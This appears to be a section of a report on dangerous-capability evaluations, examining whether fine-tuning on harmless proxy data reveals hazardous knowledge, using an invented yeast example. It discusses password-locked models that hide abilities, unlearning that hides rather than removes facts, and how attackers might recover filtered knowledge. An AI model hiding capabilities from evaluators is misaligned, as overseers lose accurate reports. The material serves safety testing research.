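Suppose the supplier of the invented yeast Marlow 7 once posted its leaflet online, and the leaflet ended up in the model's original training text. The model may have stored the 26 °C limit but still not mention it when a student describes a flask in which nothing grew. Training on yoghurt records could teach the model to check what temperature each culture tolerates, and it might then mention 26 °C, even though that number appears in no yoghurt record. Testers who had kept the leaflet out of their own data might wrongly conclude that the model had learned the limit from the yoghurt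 records.

Latent facts seem to be common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and separated the facts a model had stored from those it could recall. The strongest models had stored over 95% of the facts tested, so their main problem was recall. Recall failed most often on rare facts and on reversed questions (a model may name the author of an obscure novel but fail to name the novel when given the author). It improved when models could think before answering. Restricted facts are probably rarer in training text than facts from Wikipedia, so models will have stored fewer of them, but those they have stored are more likely to be latent.

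### Mathematics training and science facts

If thinking helps recall, then training a model to reason should bring out facts that are not in the training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They fine-tuned two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, on about 462,000 competition mathematics problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and then tested them on science.

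On the 448 graduate-level science questions of GPQA, Qwen rose from 35.3% to 39.5% and Llama from 28.1% to 36.2%. Qwen's gain has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance, but Llama's probably isn't.

Li and colleagues devised a method called KRUX to find out where the gains came from. DeepSeek-R1 reads the reasoning a model wrote for a question and lists each general fact in it as a short, self-contained statement. From a good answer about the student's failed yeast culture, it might extract "Baker's yeast dies at around 55 to 60 °C". It should leave out anything specific to the question, such as the student's mistake.

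Li and colleagues took statements that the mathematics-trained models made on GPQA and on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They turned these statements into a multiple-choice fact quiz and gave it to the versions of the models from before and after the mathematics training.

| Model and source of the facts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GPQA | 72.3% | 73.0% |
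| Qwen, MMLU-Pro | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama, GPQA | 70.9% | 68.9% |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 74.5% | 74.1% |

The base models recognised these facts about as often as the trained models did, so the mathematics training probably hadn't taught the models these facts. Each model could have gained a few useful facts and lost others, leaving its average about the same, but the gains and losses would be unlikely to balance so closely in all four cases.

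Li and colleagues also put the statements into base Qwen's prompt. The model scored 59.0% on the MMLU-Pro sample with statements from its own reasoning and 63.7% with statements from the mathematics-trained copy. Base Qwen answered the questions both times, so better reasoning at that stage can't explain the difference. The trained copy had mentioned more useful facts, most of which the base model could already recognise in a quiz.

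This is the kind of gain that an unchanged quiz score can conceal, as in the earlier example of the bacterium that needs oxygen.

Better recall does not account for the whole gain. When Li and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same list of facts, drawn from DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead:

| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-R1's facts |
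|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen after mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama after mathematics | 36.2% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 69.0% |

On MMLU-Pro, the version of Qwen trained on mathematics led the untrained version by 7.9 points, but by only 5.1 when both were given the same facts. For Llama, the lead shrank from 11.9 points to 8.5. So roughly a third of the lead may have come from recall, and the rest from skill or format. On GPQA, the lead grew when both versions were given the same facts, which suggests that the trained models made better use of them.

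The skill involved may have been mostly mathematical. Li and colleagues also compiled 1,260 especially hard questions from ten science tests, of which only 88 involved no numbers. On those 88, mathematics training raised Qwen's score from 11 correct answers to 12 and left Llama's at 12, while training on science questions raised Qwen's to 21. A modest gain in recall would be easy to miss with so few questions, but the result gives reason not to assume that mathematics training brings out facts equally well in every subject.

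### Do supplied facts narrow the search?

Giving a model a list of relevant facts also reveals which facts are relevant. If the list for the failed yeast culture includes the temperature at which yeast dies but nothing about stale packets, it points to heat as the cause. The list might then help even a model that could already recall all the facts on it. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and ran several checks.

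They reviewed statements from 300 samples of reasoning and found none that referred to details of the question or gave away the answer. But one of their published examples makes this hard to fully accept. The question asks which of four structures plays no part in a proposed gene therapy, and one of the statements listed from base Qwen's reasoning says that the process "does not involve R-loops", which are one of the four options.

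As another check, Li and colleagues gave each base model the statements that DeepSeek-R1 had extracted from that model's own reasoning. The scores hardly changed, which they take as a sign that the statements did not leak answers. The result shows that DeepSeek-R1 added little of its own, but it is weaker evidence about leaks, because a model that reads its own conclusion will probably repeat it, right or wrong, and score the same as before.

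The most useful check mixed the statements for each MMLU-Pro question with statements from five other questions in the same subject, in random order. Base Qwen gained 5.9 points from the mixed list, compared with 9.8 from the matching statements alone, and Llama gained 10.4 compared with 12.8. Most of the gain remained even though the mixed list pointed less clearly to the answer. The lost part may have come from the matching statements narrowing the search, although a longer list is also more distracting. A single fact sheet for the whole test, like the one suggested for the bacterial cultures, would be a stricter check because it couldn't be tailored to individual questions.

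The objection applies more to the value of the supplied facts than to whether training can bring out latent facts. A mathematics-trained model that mentions the right facts has narrowed its own search using knowledge it already held, and for a safety tester that is still a gain from within the model.

### Where the laboratory questions differ

Li and colleagues found a different pattern on LabBench, a set of questions about laboratory biology that includes multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA.

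| Model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| After mathematics training | 30.2% | 34.8% |
| After science training | 31.8% | 36.0% |
| Base with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 41.4% | 42.3% |

Mathematics training lowered Qwen's score by 2 points and hardly raised Llama's, while supplying the facts raised both by about 9 points. Qwen's drop means little because the score is an average over three groups of questions, and one group has only 33. A single answer in that group changes the score by about a point.

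The models may have lacked the facts that these questions require, in which case reasoning could not have brought them out, or they may have held the facts but needed a different kind of training to recall them. Li and colleagues ran the fact quiz only on statements from GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Mathematics training also didn't make Qwen better at using the facts it was given here. With DeepSeek-R1's statements, the trained version scored 41.2%, almost the same as the base model.

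Anyone testing a model's laboratory ability therefore has a reason not to rely on training in a distant field to reveal what the model already knows. Training on protocols from a neighbouring field might work better, since they draw on similar facts in similar situations, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

### Suppressed facts and filtered facts

Li and colleagues had to infer what their models held. O'Brien and colleagues had better control because they trained their own models from scratch. Besides the filtered models, they trained others on all the text, then trained those further to suppress the sensitive topic by disrupting the model's internal activity when the topic comes up.

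On ordinary tests the two kinds of model looked much alike, with low scores on the sensitive topic and nearly normal scores elsewhere. Further fine-tuning and an open-book test showed how different they were:

| Test | Topic suppressed after training | Topic filtered out beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Low scores | Low scores |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | Knowledge returned | No change |
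| With the relevant passage supplied | Poor answers | Good answers |

The unrelated text was the general Wikipedia text mentioned earlier. It restored knowledge in the suppressed models but not in the filtered ones, so the suppressed models can hardly have learned the facts from it and must already have held them.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the sensitive topic, and the models remained substantially resistant to learning it. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach new facts. If even on-topic text teaches the facts so slowly, rapid recovery after training on unrelated text suggests that the model already held them. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that 305 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms, so the result doesn't show that the models would remain resistant after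 much more training.

The open-book test had 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well, which shows that filtering had left intact their general ability to read and use a text. The test didn't measure whether they could apply a fact at the right point in a long protocol, which is much harder than finding an answer in a paragraph.

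All of these models had 6.9 billion weights, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. A larger model with more training might infer a filtered fact from scattered hints, or learn it from the few documents that a filter misses. The tests were also multiple choice, sometimes with the shortcuts described earlier, so they are weak evidence of what the models would produce unprompted.

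### How to tell a latent fact from an absent one

Testers usually can't compare a finished model with an otherwise identical one trained without the facts in question. They can instead look for latent facts by training the model on some facts and then asking it about others that don't follow from them. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to study unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget.

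They set a strict standard for forgetting. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. A model has truly lost this fact only if its weights would be no different had the right answer been 1949. In the notation of the previous section,

I(F; model after unlearning) = 0.

Deeb and Roger used sets of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. After a model had apparently forgotten a whole set, they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. This result held for all three unlearning methods they tried on facts from the original training, as long as the method left the model's other knowledge largely intact.

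The 88% includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the retrained model scores 88% of that, or 61.6%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the retrained model has recovered 36.6 of the original's 45 points above chance, or about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The conclusion also depends on the facts being independent of one another. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented people with random years of birth, then took a model that had never seen these facts and trained it on most of the answers. It scored at most 31.2% on the remaining people, not far above guessing. A tester who sees a much larger rise in accuracy on facts like these can be fairly confident that the model already held them.

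A result with no rise in accuracy is much harder to interpret. When models had learned the invented birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, retraining brought back little after two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned through fine-tuning are easier to remove. But they warn that their test cannot prove a fact is gone, because each fact might be hidden in a different place in the model, so that bringing out some would not bring out the rest.

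They also built a model that hid some birthdays they knew it still held. It answered correctly for only 35% of the hidden birthdays, compared with 82% of the others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones to 83%. The test can therefore find facts that a model selectively hides, at least in this artificial case.

Whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability can depend on the training data. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Fine-tuning on one branch of mathematics, without the password, restored performance in the other branches too. On MMLU's exam questions, which depend more on facts, the result varied with the subject of the training data.

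In those experiments, the training problems came from fields in which the model was hiding its ability. Fine-tuning was not very effective when the problems came from a field where it hid nothing. The second case is more worrying for proxy data, because a model may answer freely about yoghurt and hold back only about the target field. By contrast, the suppressed models that O'Brien and colleagues tested recovered after training on ordinary Wikipedia text. Plausibly, a password-locked model has learned a rule about when to perform well, and training in an unaffected field does not penalize that rule. The suppression in O'Brien and colleagues' models may have been more fragile, so that almost any further training would undo it.

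Models that fail to recall a fact for ordinary reasons may behave differently from both. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models' hidden abilities may have been unusually easy to bring out because they had trained the models to be good at those tasks.

Recent work on unlearning suggests why harmless data can bring facts back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that unrelated fine-tuning tended to move a network's weights back along the path they had taken during unlearning, which random drift would not explain. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the recovery in language models to syntax. If that is right, proxy exercises worded like the target questions might bring out more facts than exercises that are only on a similar subject. In that case, testers should vary the wording of their proxy data before concluding that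 a model does not hold the facts.

The form of the fact quiz matters too. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that for five unlearning methods, models generally recovered more of the forgotten knowledge on questions that linked several facts than on direct questions. A quiz of short, direct questions, such as the one proposed for the yeast example, could miss facts that a model would recall when working through a problem.

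A calculation shows how much a failure to recover a fact is worth. Suppose testers think it equally likely that a fact is latent or absent, and that their training would bring out a latent fact 60% of the time. If the fact does not appear, and lucky guesses are negligible, the chance that it is latent is

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%.

If the training brings out 90% of latent facts, the chance falls to about 9%. Testers can estimate this rate by hiding harmless facts in a copy of the model, as Deeb and Roger did, and counting how many the adjacent data bring back. The estimate will be too high if these facts are easier to recover than naturally latent ones.

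The most direct comparison is with a model that never had the facts. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this with knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as lists of numbers and are much simpler than language models. It applies the same harmless fine-tuning to a model that has unlearned certain facts and to one retrained without them, and counts as a leak only what the unlearned model recovers beyond the retrained one. For a large language model, retraining a second copy from scratch would usually cost too much. Testers then have to rely on the developer's records of the original training text, which may confirm that a fact was included but can seldom rule it out.

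## What can a test based on proxy data show, and what can it not?

A high score after training on proxy data is strong evidence that a model could become dangerous. A low score is weaker evidence that the model could not, because it may lack only a few facts that a malicious user already knows or could easily find.

### The proxy gap and its two parts

The proxy gap is G = T − P, where T is a model's score on the target test after training on the real target data, and P is its score after training on proxy data. Part of the gap may be a skill shortfall, if the model didn't learn every method the target field uses from the adjacent field. The rest is a fact shortfall, because the proxy data leave out the restricted facts.

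Open-book runs would separate the two. Let T* and P* be the scores of the same two models when a sheet of the relevant facts comes with every question. Then

G = (T* − P*) + [(P* − P) − (T* − T)].

T* − P* is the skill shortfall, the difference that remains when both models have the facts. The expression in square brackets is the fact shortfall, how much more the sheet helps the proxy-trained model than the target-trained one. The simpler expression P* − P would overstate the fact shortfall, because fine-tuning teaches facts poorly and the sheet may also help the target-trained model.

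Testers who can't obtain the target data can't measure T or T*. If they also don't have the facts, they can't measure P*, so they know only P.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions. Fifty need only skill, and the other 50 need the same skill and a restricted fact. The developer has decided that a model scoring 60 or more is too dangerous to release.

| Run | Skill only (of 50) | Skill and a fact (of 50) | Total |
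|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| After proxy training | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| After proxy training, with facts supplied | 40 | 38 | 78 |

Proxy training doubled the score on the questions that need only skill. It did not raise the score on the others, where the five correct answers may be lucky guesses. The developer would report, based on the closed-book total of 45, that the model stayed well below the threshold even after further training. But when given the facts, the same model scores 78 and is too dangerous to release.

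The model would have passed the closed-book test however skilled it was. With perfect skill, it would have answered all 50 of the skill-only questions and perhaps five of the rest, and a total of 55 is still a pass. We therefore can't tell from the pass whether the model's skill is at a dangerous level.

The closed-book totals also understate how much proxy training improved the model's skill. The base model solved 40% of the skill-only questions. If it did about as well on the others when given the facts, it would get about 19 of them right, for an open-book total of 39. On that estimate, proxy training added 20 points to the closed-book score but about 39 to the open-book score, so about half of the gain appears only when the model is given the facts.

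Suppose also that the model would have scored 80 if trained on the target data, or 82 with the fact sheet. The proxy gap would then be 80 − 45 = 35 points, made up of a skill shortfall of 82 − 78 = 4 points and a fact shortfall of (78 − 45) − (82 − 80) = 31 points. The closed-book score would be badly misleading, even though the proxy data had taught the model nearly all the skill that the target data could teach.

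### Who could supply the facts?

Which of 45 and 78 is the better guide depends on whether the missing facts are latent in the model and, if they are absent, whether a malicious user could obtain them.

| Restricted facts | Low closed-book score | High closed-book score |
|---|---|---|
| Latent in the model | Weak evidence of safety | Strong evidence of danger |
| Absent, but the user can get them | Almost no evidence of safety | Strong evidence of danger |
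| Absent, and the user can't get them | Fair evidence of safety from that user | Evidence of skill, but the user may still be unable to finish the task |

The answer depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues define inability relative to a tier of attacker, who must be unable to use the model to perform as well as a higher tier. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of people who might misuse an open-weight model. Ordinary users don't modify the weights, skilled developers fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and well-resourced actors also have proprietary data. Well-resourced actors may therefore already have a fact that the other three groups can't get.

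Marlow 7, the invented yeast from earlier, stops growing above 26 °C. If that limit is latent, the testers and the attacker both have a model that contains it. A low score may mean only that training on the testers' yoghurt records failed to bring it out, and an attacker with different training data might succeed. A low score is better evidence if the testers know that their training usually brings out most latent facts. A high score means that the model can do the task without anyone supplying the limit, even if the testers don't realise that the model already contained it.

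Suppose the model has not learned the limit, but the supplier sends its leaflet to anyone who asks. A low closed-book score is hardly reassuring, because an attacker can get the figure from the leaflet and include it in the prompt. A low score with the leaflet supplied is much more reassuring, because the model must lack something else, probably skill.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can search for the harmful information probably offers limited help, because people could use the same search tool themselves. This is convincing when the fact is the whole answer, but not in the 100-question example, where the facts alone would raise the base model's score only to about 39. Someone who has read the leaflet still has to work out why nothing grew in the flask, and a skilled model can help with that.

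On the other hand, a person or a model may not think to look for a fact, even when it is easy to get. A student who doesn't suspect the temperature has no reason to send for the leaflet. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field on the web. They expect the same of models, but know of no direct test on large ones. A fact sheet also shows which facts matter, so a model that has to find its own facts may score well below 78.

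Finally, suppose the supplier keeps the figure in a safe. An attacker who can't open the safe can't train on the figure either, so neither the attacker nor the testers can obtain the target-data score T. A low score is then reasonable evidence about this attacker, if the testers trained the model well. A high score is possible if few questions need the figure, but it may be a false alarm.

However, a fact may not stay out of reach. The figure could leak after the developer has released the weights, when nobody can take them back. Tse and colleagues also point out that people with few resources can download versions that better-equipped groups have modified, so one group that had the figure could train it into a copy for everyone else. Skill can also sometimes replace the fact. A model that is good at troubleshooting might suggest growing Marlow 7 in six flasks at different temperatures, which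 would reveal the limit to within a few degrees by morning.

### Why a high score is stronger evidence than a low one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may have many causes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. They cite a cybersecurity test on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the model better scaffolding, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might still reach the required level by learning from material in its prompt.

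With proxy data, a capable model may also fail because it lacks facts. Suppose a proxy test gives high scores to half of the models that an attacker could make dangerous, and to 5% of the rest. A high score then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.50 / 0.05 = 10, and a low score multiplies them by 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of danger is 91% after a high score and 34% after a low one. For a low score to cut the odds tenfold, the test would have to give high scores to about 90% of the dangerous models. The closed-book test of 100 questions would miss all of those that lacked only the facts.

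Wallace and colleagues write that a poor score on their tests in simulated computer networks strongly indicates that a model lacks key skills, but that a good score would not guarantee that it had reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability.

The two views are compatible because they address different questions. Barnett and Thiergart mainly ask whether a score reveals everything the model could do, and a low score may not. Wallace and colleagues ask whether success on the test would carry over to real attacks. Their simulated networks are simpler than real ones, so a model that fails on them would presumably fail on real ones too, but a model that succeeds might still fail outside the simulation.

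A low score therefore supports the argument that a model can't do the real task only if the test requires nothing that the real task doesn't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes basing such arguments on tasks closely correlated with capabilities that are necessary for causing severe harm. A closed-book test of obtainable facts requires more than the real task does, because an attacker's model doesn't have to remember those facts.

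A high proxy score has a similar limitation. It is stronger evidence of what a model can work out than of what its user can accomplish, because answering questions is different from helping somebody do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of novices in a laboratory. Its premise was that models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but few studies had examined whether they helped people with physical work.

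In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that studies of how much a model helps a malicious user be large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. Researchers who find no significant effect should also have to show that any real effect lies within limits set in advance.

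These standards protect against chance, but not against facts that are missing from every run. A score of 45 out of 100 has a standard error of about 5 points, so plausible values run from about 35 to 55, all below the threshold of 60. A test with 1,000 questions of the same kinds would narrow the range around 45 and make the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to check that performance on a proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on the proxy. Their example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25, which could leave almost three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained. The check could also miss gaps in a model's factual knowledge. A proxy validated on harmless tasks whose facts are public may predict performance on all of them but not on a task that depends on restricted facts.

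### When format makes a high score misleading

Practice with the test format can lift a model over the threshold, and whether that is a false alarm depends on what the model learned. If it learned only to state answers it could already work out, the high score is accurate and the earlier low score was misleading. This probably explains much of the improvement in the base models that Wang and Heckel tested, which nearly caught up with fine-tuned versions after practice. Testers shouldn't credit such a gain to the adjacent field, but they should still treat the model as dangerous.

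A high score is misleading if the model has learned to earn marks without the ability the test is meant to measure. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test, always picking the longest option scores 46%. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. It scores 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5%. If fine-tuning then teaches it to pick the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer, and this works equally well on those questions, it scores 30 + 0.46 × 70, or about 62%. Testers using a 60% threshold would then classify the model as dangerous, although fine-tuning had taught it no biology.

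Written tests have the same problem if the grader prefers a certain style. A high score is strong evidence of danger only after testers have ruled out such shortcuts.

### Is skill or information the bottleneck?

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testing can provide one for a model's full abilities, but they accept that testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. In Redwood Research's development of this idea, the developer substitutes a team of testers for the attackers, and the team's best result bounds the risk if the team is more capable than the attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. If somebody publishes a better way to fine-tune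 models, the team can use it too.

Redwood describes this as a comparison of labour and skills. When the testers use proxy data, the comparison also has to cover information. A hundred contractors with a large collection of yoghurt records know less about Marlow 7 than one former employee of its supplier. The contractors could be better at every part of fine-tuning and still produce a less capable model.

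Using proxy data also assumes that the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Redwood suggests that developers repeat their tests as methods improve, which works while the developer controls the model. But the entire machine-learning research community can keep improving an open-weight model indefinitely, and Redwood doubts that any team could stand in for that community. Barnett and Thiergart note that once the weights are public, attackers are in essentially the same position as the testers.

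The best argument for proxy tests is that skill is the bottleneck and facts are easy to look up. Tse and colleagues define bottleneck capabilities as those whose presence or absence most directly determines whether someone can cause a particular harm. On this view, a published temperature is rarely the bottleneck, because anyone can find it in a minute, while learning to diagnose a failed experiment takes years. Testers can test that skill on harmless material and let the model look up the facts.

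Wallace and colleagues designed their tests of gpt-oss this way. Most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for bottleneck steps, and the model had a web browser. In cybersecurity, at least, a lack of published information did not seem to limit the model. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time, and most of the failures the researchers observed were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. A model that fails for these reasons will probably also fail for an attacker, unless the attacker is better at training it.

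Redwood gives another reason to train on material that differs from the test. Proxy data reduce the risk of teaching the model a new ability when the aim is to reveal what it can already do. But an attacker who has the target data has no reason to avoid teaching the model something new, so a test based on proxy data may underestimate the worst case.

The best argument against proxy tests is that the decisive facts can't be looked up. Some are unwritten, like the yoghurt maker's knowledge of what graininess usually means, and others are secret. Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity training set contained no real examples of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. They also concede that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might have improved the model further. A browser can't supply facts that aren't online, so an attacker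 with years of experience in the field or a private database may get a much higher score from the same model.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence from chemistry. Fine-tuning an open-weight model on closely related harmless data closed about 40% of the gap between it and a stronger, unrestricted model. Data from more distant fields closed much less, and harmful data closed more. The harmless data helped considerably, as one would expect if skill transfers, and the harmful data helped more, as one would expect if the harmless data left out important facts. But a shortfall in skill could also explain the difference, so the result is evidence of a proxy gap that does not show how much of the gap is due to missing facts and how much to missing skill.

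In both cases, skill can transfer between neighbouring fields, and a dangerous task may also need facts. The cases differ in whether the testers can give the model every important fact that the attacker could give it. If they can, a low score after thorough training with those facts supplied is a sound basis for an inability argument. If they can't, the model may have failed only because the testers knew less than the attacker.

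The answer will differ between tasks and between attackers, and there is little evidence for any of them. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous data, and how much data that would take. They also say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hold attackers back. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so getting the data could be the main obstacle left. The testers' score is a fair estimate of what most attackers could achieve if the real data are hard to get, because those attackers will also have to train on proxy data. If attackers can easily get the real data, the testers have underestimated the danger by the full proxy gap.

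## How can testers allow for the facts that proxy data leave out?

Testers can ask people who know the restricted facts to supply them during the test, or they can use invented facts to check whether the model can apply information it has never seen. They can also measure how well training carries over between two harmless fields, and leave a safety margin for whatever they couldn't measure. Supplying the real facts comes closest of the four to showing what a well-informed attacker could do.

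### Letting cleared people supply the facts

A developer can fine-tune a model on proxy data and then give it to people who are legally allowed to hold the restricted facts, such as government scientists with security clearance. These testers run the target test once without a fact sheet and once with one. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model would score 45 from memory and 78 with the facts. The facts appear only in the prompts, so the model's weights never contain them. The prompts and answers are still sensitive, so the test has to run on secure computers.

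This proposal is inferred from experiments, mainly those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant passage. Casper and colleagues add that some unlearning methods protected models against such open-book questions only until someone tampered with the weights. The cleared team should therefore test the fine-tuned model as well as the released one.

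The open-book run misses any fact that the team doesn't know or can't write down. It also leaves out the skill that training on the real data would have added. It may overestimate an attacker who would never find the facts.

The main difficulty is finding people who know the missing facts. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency, notes that information about some risks may be closely guarded and that developers may not have access to the necessary expertise. Outsiders also can't check a result that depends on a secret fact sheet.

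The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* bars developers who sign it from storing or analysing outside evaluators' prompts, or the model's answers, without the evaluators' permission. Under this rule, a cleared team could use its fact sheet without showing it to the developer. The code's requirements for outside evaluators cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not access to restricted facts.

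### Inventing the missing facts

Testers without clearance to see the real facts can use made-up ones. They might write a supplier's catalogue of 20 imaginary yeast strains and ask the model why various cultures failed. No model can have learned the catalogue from its original training text, and a leak would harm nobody.

A model might name temperature as the fault only because it is a common one, so the testers should write two versions. In the first, Marlow 7 stops growing above 26 °C, so a flask left at 30 °C is too warm. In the second, the limit is 36 °C, so something else must be wrong. If the model names temperature in 80% of answers with the first version and 15% with the second, it is using the catalogue. If the figures are 80% and 75%, the catalogue has little effect on its answers.

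The testers can also train a copy of the model on the invented facts, to simulate an attacker who trains on the real ones. The models of Zhao and colleagues reasoned poorly with facts they had learned through fine-tuning, so this copy may well do worse than one that can read the catalogue.

This method needs few resources and other researchers can repeat it, but it measures only whether a model can use new facts, not how many facts the dangerous task requires or whether the model already knows them. A tidy catalogue may be easier to use than real information, which can be incomplete or contradictory. But a real fact may be easier to use than an arbitrary number, because it may fit what the model already knows about the field.

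The case for using invented facts this way is also an inference. Deeb and Roger, Kaplan and colleagues, and Dang and colleagues all trained models on invented facts, but they studied how models learn and forget, not how models troubleshoot.

### Calibrating on two harmless fields

Testers can't measure the proxy gap in a field whose data they can't get, but they can measure it in a harmless one. Suppose field A is yoghurt and field B is yeast. They give the yeast test to the base model, to a copy trained on yoghurt records and to a copy trained on yeast records, after the same format practice for all three. The yeast-trained copy provides the ceiling. The transfer ratio is

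r = (A-trained score − base score) / (B-trained score − base score).

If the scores are 30, 45 and 60, then r = (45 − 30) / (60 − 30) = 0.5, which means that training on yoghurt produced half the gain that training on yeast did.

The testers could use this ratio to estimate a ceiling for the hazardous field. If proxy training raises the score on the hazardous test from 20 to 32, and the ratio is again 0.5, training on the real data would raise the score by 12 / 0.5 = 24 points, from 20 to 44.

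The estimate needs a large test. With 100 questions, the ratio of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.9, and the ceiling could be as low as 33 or as high as the test allows. With 1,000 questions, the true ratio would probably be between 0.4 and 0.6.

A single ratio can also mislead because it combines facts and skill. Suppose half of the yeast questions need a fact found only in yeast records, while the other half supply every fact they need:

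| Yeast test | Base | Trained on yoghurt | Trained on yeast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact items (of 50) | 15 | 15 | 28 | 0 |
| Skill items (of 50) | 15 | 30 | 32 | 0.88 |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 60 | 0.5 |

Training on the yoghurt records gave the model nearly all of the skill and none of the facts. The overall ratio is 0.5 only because 17 of the 30 points gained from yeast training came from skill items and 13 from fact items. A test with a different mix of skill and fact items would have a different ratio.

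Suppose the real data would also raise the score on the hazardous test from 30 to 60, but with 24 points from fact items and 6 from skill items. Proxy training would add only 0.88 × 6, or about 5 points. If the testers divided this by 0.5, they would expect the real data to add about 11 points and put the ceiling at 41 instead of 60.

With separate ratios, the testers would correctly estimate a gain of 6 points on the skill items. They would also see that they can't estimate the gain on the fact items from the proxy score, because a ratio of zero means the score contains no information about it. They would need the cleared team to estimate that gain.

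Published results suggest that ratios vary widely. Guha and colleagues' scores on science questions give a ratio of about 0.94 for programming data with long answers and 0.51 for programming data with short ones. In *How2Everything*, training on science produced about 0.93 of the gain on food procedures that training on food did. Training on food produced only 0.23 of the gain on science procedures that training on science did, but the gains were small enough that chance could have affected both figures. Kaunismaa and colleagues' figure of about 40% for chemistry is a related measure, but their ceiling was a stronger model, not the same model trained on the target data.

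A ratio from a harmless pair may not hold for a hazardous one. The base model's original training text probably included a great deal about yeast, so yoghurt training may bring out latent facts and raise the ratio. If the developer filtered the hazardous field out of that text, there will be fewer latent facts to bring out. NIST warns more generally that performance on one task may not be reliable evidence about another, even when the two seem related.

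Poor training on field B also distorts the ratio. If the yeast-trained model had reached only 50, the ratio would have been 15 / 20 = 0.75, and the testers would have underestimated the ceiling for the hazardous field.

Testers can make the harmless pair more realistic by choosing a field B whose important facts became public only after the model's original training ended. They can also try several pairs and use the lowest ratio for skill, which gives the highest ceiling. This requires complete data for every field and two training runs per pair, but no clearance.

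The transfer ratio is inferred from the evidence, but some of the precautions have a published source. When tests use harmless laboratory tasks in place of dangerous ones, NIST suggests using several such tasks, documenting the assumptions that connect them to real capabilities, and asking scientific and national security experts to check the connection.

### Leaving a safety margin

NIST defines a safety margin as the buffer that a developer leaves between the risk it measured and the risk the model may actually pose. NIST's example is the extra time, resources and knowledge that malicious actors may have. The margin therefore covers facts that proxy data leave out, but the developer has to decide how large it should be.

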